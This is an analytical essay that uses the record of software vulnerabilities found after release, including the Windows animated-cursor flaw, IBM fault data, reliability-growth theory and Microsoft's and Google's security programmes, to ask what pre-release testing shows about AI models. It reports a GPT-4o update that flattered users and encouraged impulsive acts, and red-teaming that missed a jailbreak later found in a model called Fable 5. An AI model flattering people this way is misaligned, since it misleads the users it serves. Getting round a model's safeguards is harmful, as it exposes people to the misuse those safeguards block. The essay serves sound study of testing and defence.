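# What the discovery of software vulnerabilities after release tells us about AI models

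## The argument from software and the terms it uses

Software companies test their products before release, yet people keep finding serious security flaws in them for years afterward. Writers on AI risk often use this record to argue about language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from large amounts of text, and people operate them in ordinary language. The writers reason that if vendors with decades of practice cannot ship an operating system free of dangerous mistakes, then passing a developer's tests may also be weak evidence that a model is safe.

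A Windows flaw disclosed in 2007 is a fairly typical example of a software vulnerability found after release. The part of Windows that loads animated mouse pointers could copy more data into a region of memory than it could hold. This error, called a buffer overflow, can let whoever supplied the data take over the machine. Stone (2007), in *Microsoft Security Advisory 935423 posted*, warned customers that visiting a web page or opening an email was enough to expose them to an attack. The faulty code was seven years old. It came from Windows 2000, and Microsoft had carried it into Vista, its newest system at the time.

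Microsoft missed this flaw despite taking several precautions. *Microsoft to Fix Development with Lessons Learned from ANI* (Vaas, 2007) reports that its programmers replaced more than 140,000 calls to risky functions with safer ones for Vista, but the function behind this flaw was not on their list. The company also ran static analysis, in which a program reads source code and flags suspicious passages. Michael Howard, an architect of Microsoft's secure-development programme, explained in Computerworld's *Microsoft explains how the ANI bug got baked into Vista* that the tools gave this pattern a very low priority because flagging it properly would have overwhelmed the staff with false alarms. Testers had also fuzzed the cursor code, feeding it large amounts of malformed data to see what breaks, but none of their test files held enough records of the type needed to trigger the flaw.

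The AI case is from April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update was released despite this. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but no test on the launch checklist measured sycophancy. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

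The two cases are only partly alike. Somebody had to hunt for the cursor flaw, while the sycophancy appeared in ordinary conversation with no attacker involved. OpenAI also had some warning from its expert testers, some of whom had remarked that the model felt slightly off. The company launched it anyway because the user data looked good, and later called that the wrong decision. The failure was therefore partly one of judgement, and more testing of the same sort might not have helped.

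### The life of a vulnerability

*A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (Nguyen and Massacci, 2013) adopts a definition of a vulnerability as a mistake in the specification, development or configuration of software that allows its execution to violate the security policy. The policy is the set of rules about who may do what, such as read a file or run a program. "Flaw" is a looser word that also covers behaviour in an AI model that the developer would want to fix.

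Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* divides the life of a vulnerability into six events. *Introduction* is the release of software that contains the vulnerability. *Discovery* happens when somebody finds it. In *private exploitation*, the finder or a small group around them uses it to break into systems. *Disclosure* is the publication of a description of it, and *public exploitation* begins when attackers in general start using it. In the *fix release*, the vendor issues a patch, which is a change that removes the flaw. The order can vary, and disclosure and the fix release often happen on the same day.

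The harm a vulnerability causes depends a good deal on who finds it first. If a researcher with no wish to exploit it (a "white hat") finds it, the vendor can prepare a patch privately and publish it together with the description of the flaw. Attacks still follow, because attackers now know about the flaw and many machines stay unpatched for months, but there is no earlier period of secret exploitation. If a "black hat" finds it first, a few people can exploit it while the vendor and its customers know nothing. Rescorla writes the cost of break-ins as C_pub in the white-hat case and C_priv + C_pub in the black-hat case, so the benefit of white-hat discovery is C_priv, the cost of break-ins before disclosure. He thinks this probably overstates the benefit, since administrators patch faster when they know that attacks are under way.

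Microsoft learned of the cursor flaw from both a researcher and an attack. A researcher at the security firm Determina reported it to Microsoft on 20 December 2006, according to Budd (2007) in *Update on Microsoft Security Advisory 935423*, and Microsoft began work on a patch. On 28 March 2007 the antivirus company McAfee told Microsoft about a live attack that turned out to use the same flaw. Determina had not made the flaw public, and by Budd's account other people had found it independently, which the field calls rediscovery. Microsoft published an advisory the next morning, when the attacks still looked narrowly targeted. Within days Virus Bulletin (2007), in *Animated cursor flaw patched out of cycle*, reported security firms' counts of over 100 and then over 150 websites carrying the exploit. Demonstration code was also circulating by then, and Microsoft brought the patch forward by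 a week to 3 April, as Budd (2007) announced in *Latest on security update for Microsoft Security Advisory 935423*.

Microsoft released the patch 104 days after the first report. For at least the last six of those days, the flaw was a zero-day, meaning a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a patch is publicly available. Customers then still had to install the patch on the affected systems, which US-CERT's *Microsoft Update for Windows Animated Cursor Vulnerability* (2007) lists as Windows 2000, XP, Server 2003 and Vista.

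### Testing, safeguards and jailbreaks

Pre-release testing is what a developer does to find flaws before customers have the product. For Windows, this included code review, static analysis and fuzzing. For a model like GPT-4o, OpenAI described automated evaluations on fixed sets of questions, long hands-on sessions by experienced staff, safety evaluations that can block a launch, and finally a trial that gives a small share of users the new model so the company can compare their reactions.

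Red teaming is testing in which employees or outsiders act as attackers and try to make a system do what it should not. A bug bounty opens the same work to strangers and pays them for what they find. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 people tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and filed 200 reports. The organisers paid out $7,400 (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024, *To Err is AI*).

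Much red teaming of models tests their safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, add classifiers (smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous questions or answers), and monitor accounts for signs of misuse. Combining several imperfect measures is called defence in depth. A jailbreak is an input, or a method of making inputs, that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Most are narrow and unlock one behaviour. Developers worry far more about universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain such as cyberattacks.

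An AI model case from June 2026 matches the cursor flaw more closely because it involved an adversarial search. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had red-teamed the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them had found a universal jailbreak. Three days after the release, having learnt that researchers at Amazon could get around the safeguards, the US government put the model under export controls, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a new classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also turned away more harmless requests. Users regained access on 1 July.

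Anthropic says the bypass was minor because the model had identified some software vulnerabilities that weaker models on the market could also identify. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying this, although it did name the models it compared. However serious the bypass was, a large and apparently competent testing effort recorded no universal jailbreak, and outsiders found a bypass of some kind within days.

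Fable 5 is a hosted model, which means people can use it only through servers that Anthropic or its partners run. Anthropic could therefore withdraw it in an evening and change its safeguards for every user at once. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall those copies.

### The five premises

With these terms the argument can be set out in numbered steps.

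1. *Testing before release leaves flaws behind.* Testers have limited time, they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and they mostly look for the kinds of fault that they have already thought of.

2. *Search effort after release far exceeds the vendor's.* Search effort here means all the work, by people or machines, that goes into looking for flaws. After release that includes academics, bounty hunters, criminals and intelligence services. One might add the users who look for nothing and stumble on a flaw anyway, as happened with GPT-4o.

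3. *An attacker needs only one flaw.* The defender has to close every way in, whereas the attacker can choose whichever one is still open. Rescorla credits the security engineer Ross Anderson with the formal version of this point, which uses the mathematics of reliability.

4. *Finding and fixing does not soon exhaust the supply.* Each patch removes a flaw, so a product ought to fail less often as the patches accumulate, an effect that engineers call reliability growth. Given enough of it, new discoveries would fall off for good because few findable flaws remained. That would be depletion. The premise allows that depletion may come eventually and denies that it comes soon enough to help; Rescorla, for one, could not rule out from his data that the discovery rate stays constant for long periods.

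5. *AI models resemble software in these respects.* The first four premises are about programs. Without the fifth they imply nothing about models.

The conclusion is that a clean pre-release test is weak evidence of how a model will fare in use.

A clean test result is "weak evidence" that a model has no serious flaw if it only slightly lowers the probability of one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of models of some type have at least one serious flaw at release, and that the developer's tests have a 30% chance of exposing it. A clean result then lowers the probability that the model has a serious flaw from 90% to about 86%. If the tests had a 95% chance of exposing the flaw, the same result would lower the probability to about 31%. Readers therefore can't judge how strong the evidence is when a developer reports a clean result without saying how likely the tests were to expose a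 flaw.

This conclusion rests mainly on premises 1 and 2. Premises 3 and 4 mainly concern how much harm a surviving flaw can do and whether patching can ever solve the developer's problem. A person could accept the conclusion about testing and still think that AI developers will cope well after release.

Premise 5 is the one a sceptic should challenge. The cursor flaw was in identifiable lines of code that a programmer could correct, whereas GPT-4o's sycophancy had no such location. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together caused the problem, and the company restored the old version. The terms used for software also fit AI models imperfectly. McGregor and colleagues set out to borrow the reporting practices of software security, but concluded that "vulnerability" is not always a useful concept for a system whose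 answers vary by chance. One bad answer may be a sign of a systematic problem, or it may be part of a failure rate that was already known. These differences could weaken the argument, but they could also strengthen it if models turn out to be harder to test and repair than programs are.

### A weak reading and a strong one

People use the software precedent to support two different claims. The first, the weak reading, is that users or attackers will find some flaws in a model after its release. It needs premises 1 and 5 and only a modest version of premise 2. Hardly anyone in the industry denies it. Vaas quotes Howard telling his readers that Microsoft does not "expect perfect code—ever". Anthropic wrote that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 eventually.

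The strong reading is that people will find serious flaws faster than developers can fix them. If so, the backlog grows without limit and patching fails as a strategy. This reading is a claim about rates, and it needs all five premises, with numbers for several of them.

In a middle case, a developer may keep pace with new flaws and still always have some left to repair. Little's law, from queueing theory, states that the average number of items waiting equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one waits. Ten serious flaws a year, each open for 104 days as the cursor flaw was, would leave nearly three open on an average day. Since one is enough by premise 3, the strong reading could be false, with every flaw eventually repaired, and a patient attacker might still find a way in most of the time.

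What a developer or government should do depends heavily on which reading is true. If the weak reading were reason enough to withdraw a model, nobody could release one, as Anthropic argued when it objected to the order against Fable 5. Anthropic plans to find the major jailbreaks before malicious people do and fix them in time, which makes sense only if the strong reading is false. Microsoft took a similar approach to Windows. Stone (2007), in *SDL Lessons learned from MS07-017*, called a standing response team part of healthy secure development because, however well a company builds its software, threats will change in ways it could not have foreseen.

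Arguments from software often shift from the weak reading to the strong one. A long list of vulnerabilities in Windows supports the weak reading well, but it does not settle the strong one, because a count doesn't show how many were serious or how long each stayed open.

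## Why testing before release leaves flaws behind

Reliability growth theory supports Premise 1. Engineers developed this mathematical theory to predict how often a program will fail after a given amount of testing and repair. Anderson argues in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that it also applies to flaws that breach a security policy, as long as a product has enough of them for statistics to work and everyone counts them the same way. The theory explains how a vendor can test conscientiously, reduce failures to a low rate and still ship many flaws.

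### How removing flaws lowers the failure rate

Suppose testers run a program on inputs drawn at random from those users would supply, and a flaw causes r failures per hour on average. If the failures occur at random at a constant rate, the chance that the flaw causes none in t hours is exp(−rt). A flaw that causes one failure per 1,000 hours on average has a 37% chance of causing none in 1,000 hours of testing, but only about a 0.005% chance of causing none in 10,000 hours.

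Suppose also that programmers remove each flaw the first time it causes a failure. A flaw can then cause a failure only if it has not caused one before, so its expected contribution to the failure rate is r·exp(−rt). The program's expected failure rate is the sum of these terms over all its flaws.

Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, found a limit on this sum that requires no knowledge of the individual rates. After 1,000 hours, a flaw that strikes every ten hours has almost certainly gone. One that strikes every 100,000 hours is almost certainly still there, but it hardly matters to the failure rate. The worst flaw lies in between. The derivative of r·exp(−rt) with respect to r is (1 − rt)·exp(−rt), which is zero when r = 1/t. So the worst flaw after t hours is one that strikes about once every t hours, and it contributes 1/(e·t),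 where e is about 2.718. N flaws can contribute at most N times as much:

failure rate after t hours ≤ N/(e·t)

With 100 flaws and 1,000 hours of testing, the bound implies that the program should fail no more than once every 27 hours on average. Bishop and Bloomfield compared the bound with field records, including those of a telephone switch, and with a laboratory experiment on programs with 31 known faults. Failures were mostly rarer than the bound allowed, and the switch sometimes failed less than a tenth as often. For the field records, though, they assumed that the total number of faults was about one and a half times the number already known. This made the test easier than a real forecast, where nobody yet knows how many faults will turn up.

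### The K/t law

The bound is exact only when every flaw has the same rate. In a large program, the rates differ enormously. Suppose they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that as many flaws cause a failure once every 100 to 1,000 hours as once every million to ten million hours. Then (K/r)dr flaws have rates between r and r + dr, where K is the density of flaws on that scale, and each tenfold band of rates holds K·ln 10, or about 2.3K, flaws. Multiplying each flaw's contribution, r·exp(−rt), by K/r cancels the r, and the integral of K·exp(−rt) over all rates is K/t.

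The average time between failures is therefore t/K. With K = 10, a program tested for 10,000 hours fails about every 1,000 hours. If the even spread covers five tenfold bands, Bishop and Bloomfield's bound is about four times too pessimistic.

Each failure exposes a flaw, so the failure rate, K/t, is also the rate at which people find new flaws. Between t₁ and t₂ hours of testing, they find K·ln(t₂/t₁) flaws, a number that depends only on the ratio of the two times. Each tenfold increase in cumulative testing therefore exposes the same number of flaws, about 2.3 × K, until no rarer flaws remain.

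Suppose a vendor's testing takes a product from 1 hour of total use to 10,000 hours before release. That is four tenfold increases, which reveal about 9.2K flaws. A million users then run the product for 100 hours each, which brings the total to about 100 million hours. That is four more tenfold increases, so users find another 9.2K flaws. With K = 10, the vendor finds 92 flaws before release and users find 92 after it. If the vendor had done ten times as much testing, the product would have failed a tenth as often at release, but users would still have found 69 flaws by the time total use reached 100 million hours, only a quarter fewer.

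Time in these formulas means hours of testing or use, which affects how products' yearly counts compare. Doubling the number of users doubles the hours of use each year but halves the chance that each hour exposes something new. If the number of users stays constant, discoveries in year y after release come to roughly K/y, however many users there are. Anderson seems to miss this. He notes that Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, and infers that Linux must have had better code or more effective testing. But equal yearly counts are about what the law predicts for two products of the same age and the same K. If total hours double every year, the yearly count stays at 0.69K, even though each patch makes the product more reliable per hour of use.

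### What IBM's customers found

Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (1999), claim to have proved the K/t law for large systems under quite general assumptions. Their proof looks incomplete. It shows that the failure rate multiplied by t cannot exceed a constant, then argues that the product stays near that constant for a long time. But Bishop and Bloomfield describe a smooth distribution of failure rates across flaws, with relatively few very rare flaws, for which the overall failure rate eventually falls as 1/t². The law therefore requires many very rare flaws, and only data can show whether real programs have them.

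The classic data come from Edward Adams, who published a study of IBM's mainframe software in 1984. According to Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, he examined every failure report for nine widely used products over several years. They sort the faults by how often a single user would meet each one. The averages over the nine products are these:

| One user meets the fault once in | Share of faults | Share of the failures a typical user sees |
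|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The nine products were very similar. The share of faults in the 5,000-year class, for example, ranged only from 31.2% to 34.3%. IBM could learn of such faults only because many customers were running the same software at once.

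The rates are not spread quite evenly. From the most frequent faults to the rarest, successive tenfold bands hold 1.4%, 7.7%, 29.3% and 61.6% of the total. Brady and colleagues read the same data as steeper than K/r among the frequent faults and close to K/r among the rare ones. In the steep part, each tenfold rise in testing would find more faults than the last, so the K/t law, if anything, overstates how much testing improves reliability there. The levelling-off among the rare faults might instead be the part of a bell curve near its peak. Bishop and Bloomfield's *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* cites earlier research suggesting that rates follow such a curve on the logarithmic scale. If so, successive bands of rarer faults would eventually hold fewer faults, and reliability would improve faster than the K/t law predicts.

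Testers could not have found most of these faults by running the software. According to Ladkin (2005), even the best statistical testing can in practice find only faults that cause a failure at least once in 100,000 operational hours, or about 11 years. Only the faults in the last two rows of the table cause failures that often. They account for 53.7% of the failures that a typical user sees, but only 1.4% of the faults. The table covers faults that remained after IBM's own tests, which had presumably removed many of the common ones, so the 1.4% doesn't measure how much IBM's testing achieved. It does suggest that more of the same testing would have found few of the remaining faults.

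Cobb and Mills concluded that testers should imitate ordinary use because this finds the failures that users meet. They were promoting a development method that relies on such tests. Their advice is good for a vendor who wants fewer crashes but less good for security, since an attacker can deliberately construct the input that an ordinary customer would supply once in 5,000 years.

### Diminishing returns and the second tester

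Brady, who ran a company that sold software to investment banks, and his co-authors describe a pattern from their own work. A debugging team makes a program much more reliable in a short time, then finds fewer and fewer flaws. When a second tester takes over the apparently reliable program, several important flaws often turn up quickly.

Brady and colleagues attribute this to testers' habits. Testers try the features they know and the inputs they find convenient, so their tests first remove the frequent flaws in that region and leave flaws elsewhere untouched. Brady and colleagues call this a version of Murphy's law, because debugging removes only the minimum number of flaws needed for the program to pass the tests. A long run without failures is therefore mainly evidence about the team's own tests, and a second tester with different habits will find flaws quickly at first. A company should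 therefore have several testers work in parallel rather than one after another, so that each finds flaws more often.

Under the K/t law, a rarely used component contributes as much to the overall failure rate as a heavily used one that started with the same density of flaws. Ordinary use triggers its flaws less often, but testing also runs it less often and so removes fewer of them, and the two effects cancel.

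### When flaws become harder to find

Under the theory's assumptions, a vendor who makes flaws harder to find, for instance by keeping the source code secret, affects attackers and defenders equally. This is Anderson's equivalence result. An early version of it, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, multiplies testing time by the difficulty factor in one line and divides by it in the next. Both versions also omit the rate that should multiply each term of the sum. The result is still sound, and it follows quickly from the even spread.

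Let m be the factor by which lack of source code slows a searcher down, so that a flaw with rate r turns up at rate r/m. If defenders have tested for t hours without source code and attackers also lack it, each flaw contributes (r/m)·exp(−rt/m) to the attackers' rate of discovery. Dividing every rate by m shifts the rates along the logarithmic scale without changing their density, so the sum is still K/t, the same as if both sides had the code. The attackers' slower search offsets the larger number of flaws the defenders have left behind.

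The balance between attackers and defenders changes when only one side has the code. If the defenders tested with the code and the attackers search without it, each term becomes r·exp(−rt)/m and the sum is K/(mt), which is m times better for the defenders. If the defenders tested without the code and the attackers then obtain it, the sum is mK/t. Anderson cites an estimate that m is between 3 and 5 for mature systems.

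Even the defenders' advantage fades once most of the testing happens outside the company. If thirty employees each test with the source code for 1,000 hours, and 30,000 volunteers each test a trial version without it for 200 hours, the employees put in 30,000 hours and the volunteers 6 million. Even if lacking the code makes the volunteers a hundred times slower, their testing is worth 60,000 employee hours, twice what the employees put in.

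Anderson assumes that flaws are numerous and independent, that people find them at random, and that programmers fix each one immediately. He wanted to draw attention to the ways real systems depart from these assumptions and favour one side. His result also covers only average rates of discovery, and a million rare flaws would still favour an attacker who needs just one.

### How well the assumptions hold

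The assumption of random inputs fits security badly. Ozment (2005), in *Software Security Growth Modeling*, points out that many vulnerabilities need abnormal data that an adversary supplies on purpose. He defends the theory by arguing that users will supply every possible input over a long time and in many settings, though vulnerabilities may then surface more slowly than other faults. This argument doesn't help much with determined attackers, who may find as much in an hour of searching as ordinary users would in thousands of hours. Determined attackers can also appear suddenly. Anderson gives the example of the broadcaster Sky, which encrypted the channel carrying *Star Trek* in the early 1990s. Students in Germany could no longer watch it legally, so they put considerable energy into breaking the system. The K/t law could still hold if t counted hostile effort, but Ozment had no record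 of how many people were searching or how skilled they were.

Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, calculates how the bound on a program's failure rate changes when users run the program differently from testers. His small example has a common section of code followed by two branches, all three of equal length. If tests send 99% of runs down one branch and 1% down the other, and users then split evenly between them, the bound rises about 17-fold. An attacker who sent every input down the rarely tested branch would raise it about 34-fold by the same formula. If the tests had split evenly, neither change would have raised the bound, but Bishop doubts that testers can achieve such balance in real programs. If they never run a branch, the formula gives no bound for it. The Windows cursor flaw seems to have been close to this case, since none of Microsoft's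 fuzzing files could trigger it.

Imperfect repairs are a smaller problem for the theory. Bishop and Bloomfield show that a flaw introduced by a faulty fix is subject to the same kind of bound as the flaw it replaced, but with time counted from the date of the fix, so the original bound returns in the long run. Slow repair matters more, because the bound becomes d times higher if a flaw has to cause d failures before anyone corrects it. Anderson reports from Adams's study that IBM fixed mainframe flaws the eighth time customers reported them. It is unclear how often IBM's fixes introduced new faults. Brady and colleagues attribute to Adams a figure equivalent to about 15 new faults per 100 fixes, which would raise the total number of fixes by only 18%. Cobb and Mills report that Adams traced most failures to earlier fixes. These two accounts are hard to reconcile unless faulty fixes caused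 unusually frequent failures.

New code is a more lasting problem, because vendors keep adding it. Suppose a product has old code with K = 10 and 100 million hours of use, and the vendor adds a feature with K = 1 and 1,000 hours of testing. The old code fails once in 10 million hours, while the new feature fails once in 1,000, or 10,000 times as often. Anderson suggests that a product may settle into a rough equilibrium in which each release adds enough new flaws to cancel the gains from fixing old ones.

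Even so, ignoring old code is unsafe, as the seven-year-old cursor flaw showed. Shape of Code's *Good enough reliability models* plots how long catalogued vulnerabilities in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, survived between the release that introduced them and the release that fixed them. The number surviving drops steeply over the first 1,000 days and then declines slowly for more than 16 years. This is roughly what one would expect if flaws that occur frequently are removed before rare ones. The curve covers only vulnerabilities that somebody eventually found.

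## What security work before release achieves

In the earlier example under the K/t law, testing ten times as long before release spared users only a quarter of the flaws they would otherwise have found. A vendor can also reduce the number of flaws that get into the code by training its programmers, redesigning risky components or changing the programming language. Extra testing raises t, the hours of testing, while prevention lowers K, the density of flaws. If K halves, users find half as many flaws, however long they use the product. The theory therefore gives some reason to expect more from prevention than from extra testing. The records of Microsoft and Google allow a partial check.

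### Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle

In 2002 Bill Gates sent all Microsoft employees a memo telling them to make the company's products more secure. According to *Building Security into Windows Vista and the Microsoft Culture* (Howard, 2008), the memo led to the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a process that adds security work to every stage of development.

*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the steps. Each product team gets an adviser from a central security team. At the design stage, the product team does threat modelling, which means working out for each component what an attacker might want, how the attacker could reach it and what would stop them. The team also switches off features that most customers don't need. Programmers then follow coding rules, run static analysis, fuzz the code and review it by hand.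 Once the product works, the team holds a "security push", in which it reviews the code again, including code from earlier versions. The central team does a final review two to six months before the product is finished.

For major products, the final review includes penetration testing, in which skilled people attack the product much as red teamers attack an AI model. Microsoft's security staff considered threat modelling the most valuable part of the SDL and penetration testing a poor way to make a product secure. If the testers found many flaws, the staff concluded that the earlier work had failed and wanted the product team to redo it as well as fix the flaws.

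Windows Server 2003 was the first Microsoft operating system to go through most of this process. Its predecessor, Windows 2000, went through none of it. Microsoft's comparisons of the two vary a good deal depending on what they count and over what period. The figures below come from a Microsoft post written just before Windows Server 2003's first anniversary, eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, Hensing's *Behind The Scenes*, and a later Microsoft summary of its security work. A bulletin is a notice that accompanies a patch and may cover several vulnerabilities.

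| Measure | Windows 2000 | Windows Server 2003 | Fall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletins, not quite a year | 40 | 9 | 78% | Microsoft |
| Bulletins | 62 | 24 | 61% | eWeek |
| Vulnerabilities, first year | – | – | 63% | Hensing |
| Vulnerabilities, first two and a half years | 84 | 49 | 42% | Microsoft |

If the last two rows follow the same counting rules, the new system's advantage shrank after its first year. Attackers may have needed time to turn to it, or more people may have been searching for vulnerabilities in 2005 than in 2002. All these counts come from Microsoft, which had no severity ratings when it released Windows 2000 and rated those bulletins afterwards, when it had an interest in the result. Lipner and Howard say it is too early to claim conclusively that the SDL works, though elsewhere in the paper they write that the SDL is meeting its ultimate test.

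The evidence for SQL Server, Microsoft's database, is stronger because an outsider also counted its flaws. Hensing reports 16 bulletins in the 24 months before Service Pack 3, which included the results of a security push, and 3 in the 27 months after it. David Litchfield, a security researcher who had found many of the flaws himself, lists 14 bulletins for the earlier period and 1 for the later in *Which database is more secure?* (2006). He left out two more from each period because he considered the faulty component part of Windows, and adding them back gives Hensing's totals.

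Litchfield's list contains 55 individual flaws from December 2000 to the end of 2002 and only three from the nearly four years after that. Since 42 of the 55 date from 2002, the count would probably have fallen somewhat from that peak regardless of what Microsoft did. But even 2001 had five flaws, compared with an average of less than one a year after 2002.

Oracle's database, a rival to SQL Server, serves as a rough control. Litchfield lists 182 flaws that Oracle fixed between July 2004 and November 2006, a period in which Microsoft published no bulletin on SQL Server itself, so researchers had clearly not lost interest in databases. Litchfield also knew of good researchers who were examining SQL Server 2005, which Microsoft (2005) named among the first products to go through the complete SDL, but he had no record of how many hours they spent on it.

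SQL Server 2005 went nearly three years without a published vulnerability, according to SQLServerCentral. In July 2008, Microsoft (2008) patched four vulnerabilities in SQL Server, the more serious of which could let a logged-in attacker take complete control of a system. The bulletin also covered versions that predate the SDL, so the vulnerabilities may have come partly from old code.

### Why raw counts mislead

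One of the SQL Server bulletins from 2002 covered 15 buffer overflows, each in a different procedure, under a single catalogue number. Someone counting bulletins would record these 15 flaws as one item. Eric Schultze of the security firm Shavlik asked in Infopackets' *Once Again Microsoft Says Windows Vista 'Most Secure'*, when Microsoft was publicising Vista's record, whether a patch that fixes five issues counts as one vulnerability or five.

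Wilson's *Windows Vista Security One Year Later* reports that Microsoft fixed 36 vulnerabilities in Vista during its first year and left 30 open, compared with 68 fixed and 54 open for Windows XP. (SC Magazine reports 65 fixed for XP.) Microsoft released updates for XP on 26 days and for Vista on only nine, partly because it had moved to a monthly schedule in the meantime.

These figures compare years about half a decade apart, when different people were searching with different tools. After readers objected, Microsoft's Jeff Jones compared Vista with Service Pack 2, the version of XP then current, over the same calendar year. Vista had about half as many flaws in the first comparison, but only 28% fewer critical and important flaws in the second, according to Computerworld's *Microsoft ballyhoos Vista's lower patch count*. Howard, however, put the reduction from Service Pack 2 at about 50%,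 apparently for flaws of every severity. Even the lower figure may understate the SDL's effect, because Service Pack 2 had already been through parts of the process and Vista contained more code.

Vista's popularity is harder to allow for. A critic told SC Magazine that he knew of no businesses, military bodies or federal organisations running Vista, which left malware writers little reason to attack it. Under the K/t law, the number of users has only a weak effect on how many flaws are found. In the earlier example, a hundredth as many users would still have found half as many flaws. But the law describes people who stumble on flaws in ordinary use, while criminals choose their targets and may ignore an unpopular system.

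Search effort also changes for reasons unrelated to a product's quality. A notorious flaw can attract many reviewers, as Heartbleed did for the encryption library OpenSSL in 2014, and a larger bounty can attract more reports. Either would raise the number of vulnerabilities found while making the product safer.

Some trends in vulnerability data come from how the data were collected. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) tracked vulnerability fixes in the code of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The rate fell from about 1.4 fixes a day to under 0.1, probably because Mozilla's programmers had moved most of their work to another code repository, which the count did not cover.

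A fair comparison would follow two products of the same age for the same length of time, with a known amount of search effort on each. It would count individual flaws by the same rule, include unpatched ones, and allow for severity and the amount of code. None of the comparisons of Windows or SQL Server does all of this. Lipner and Howard mention a test that avoids some of these problems. Microsoft took flaws that outsiders had reported in older versions of Windows and checked whether the changes planned for XP Service Pack 2 would block them. This compared the versions on the same set of flaws, regardless of how much effort had gone into finding them. The changes blocked "a significant number", but Lipner and Howard give no figure, and the test could not reveal flaws that the new version introduced.

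### Fuzzing and code review

There is less evidence on individual testing methods, mainly because companies rarely publish how many hours they spend on each. For *Covariate Software Vulnerability Discovery Model to Support Cybersecurity Test & Evaluation*, Sorrentino, Silva and colleagues therefore had to create their own data. They attacked OWASP Juice Shop, a practice website that contains vulnerabilities on purpose, and logged the time they spent on each technique and the number of new vulnerabilities it exposed. A model that used the hours for each technique predicted later discoveries much better than a standard curve based on total time alone, so it seems to matter which methods a vendor pays for. Each technique would probably find fewer vulnerabilities per hour in a commercial product, which isn't built to contain them.

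Microsoft's staff thought the main methods complemented one another. As Lipner and Howard explain, static analysis catches many buffer overflows but misses other errors. Fuzzing often finds what static analysis missed, though testers have to build or configure a fuzzer for each file format or network protocol. Human reviewers look for errors that the tools do not address. Hensing credits fuzzing with exposing weaknesses in many parts of Windows that read files, and Microsoft then fixed those weaknesses in XP Service Pack 2. All three methods still missed the animated-cursor flaw.

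Such counts are hard to interpret. Finding forty flaws in testing may mean that the testers were good or that the product was bad, and it is impossible to tell from the number how many flaws remain. Google (2024) concluded that even thorough fuzzing "does not provide high assurance", since people have found vulnerabilities in code that had already been heavily fuzzed. Google also found that teams needed constant pressure to run the fuzzers and fix the bugs that turned up, so coverage stayed low.

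When an outsider reported a flaw, a Microsoft specialist searched the surrounding code for similar ones, which Hensing calls "variation hunting". Microsoft also used what it learned to update its tools and training. Litchfield thought this was a key benefit of the SDL because programmers stopped repeating their mistakes. He thought Oracle, by contrast, kept making the same ones.

### Removing a whole class of flaw

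A more radical approach is to write code in a language that prevents a given kind of mistake. The cursor flaw was a memory-safety vulnerability, meaning the program could write to memory it should not have touched. Most operating systems are written in C and C++, where programmers have to prevent such errors themselves. Rust's compiler rejects code if it cannot show that the code uses memory safely, and a running Rust program stops if it tries to go past the end of an array. Java and Kotlin also prevent most memory-safety errors.

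Google began to favour these languages for new Android code around 2019. In 2019, memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. Google put the share at 24% in 2024, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that it fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022 (Google, 2022). Based on the first nine months of 2024, Google projected 36 for the full year.

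The share of Android vulnerabilities that are memory-safety flaws avoids several of the distortions that affect the Windows counts. If twice as many people search Android for flaws, or Google doubles every bounty, reports of memory-safety flaws and of other flaws should both increase. This seems to have happened in 2023, when Google received an unusually large number of reports. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities rose slightly that year, but their share continued to fall.

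Google achieved this without rewriting most of the old code, because vulnerabilities are concentrated in new code. Based on the lifetimes of flaws in Android and the Chromium browser, Google estimates that new code has 7.4 times as many vulnerabilities per line as five-year-old code. The lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured in open-source software give a factor of 3.4. Google assumes that the number of remaining flaws falls exponentially, whereas the K/t law predicts a slower decline with a long tail of old flaws. Under either assumption, most of the early gain comes from no longer adding new flaws.

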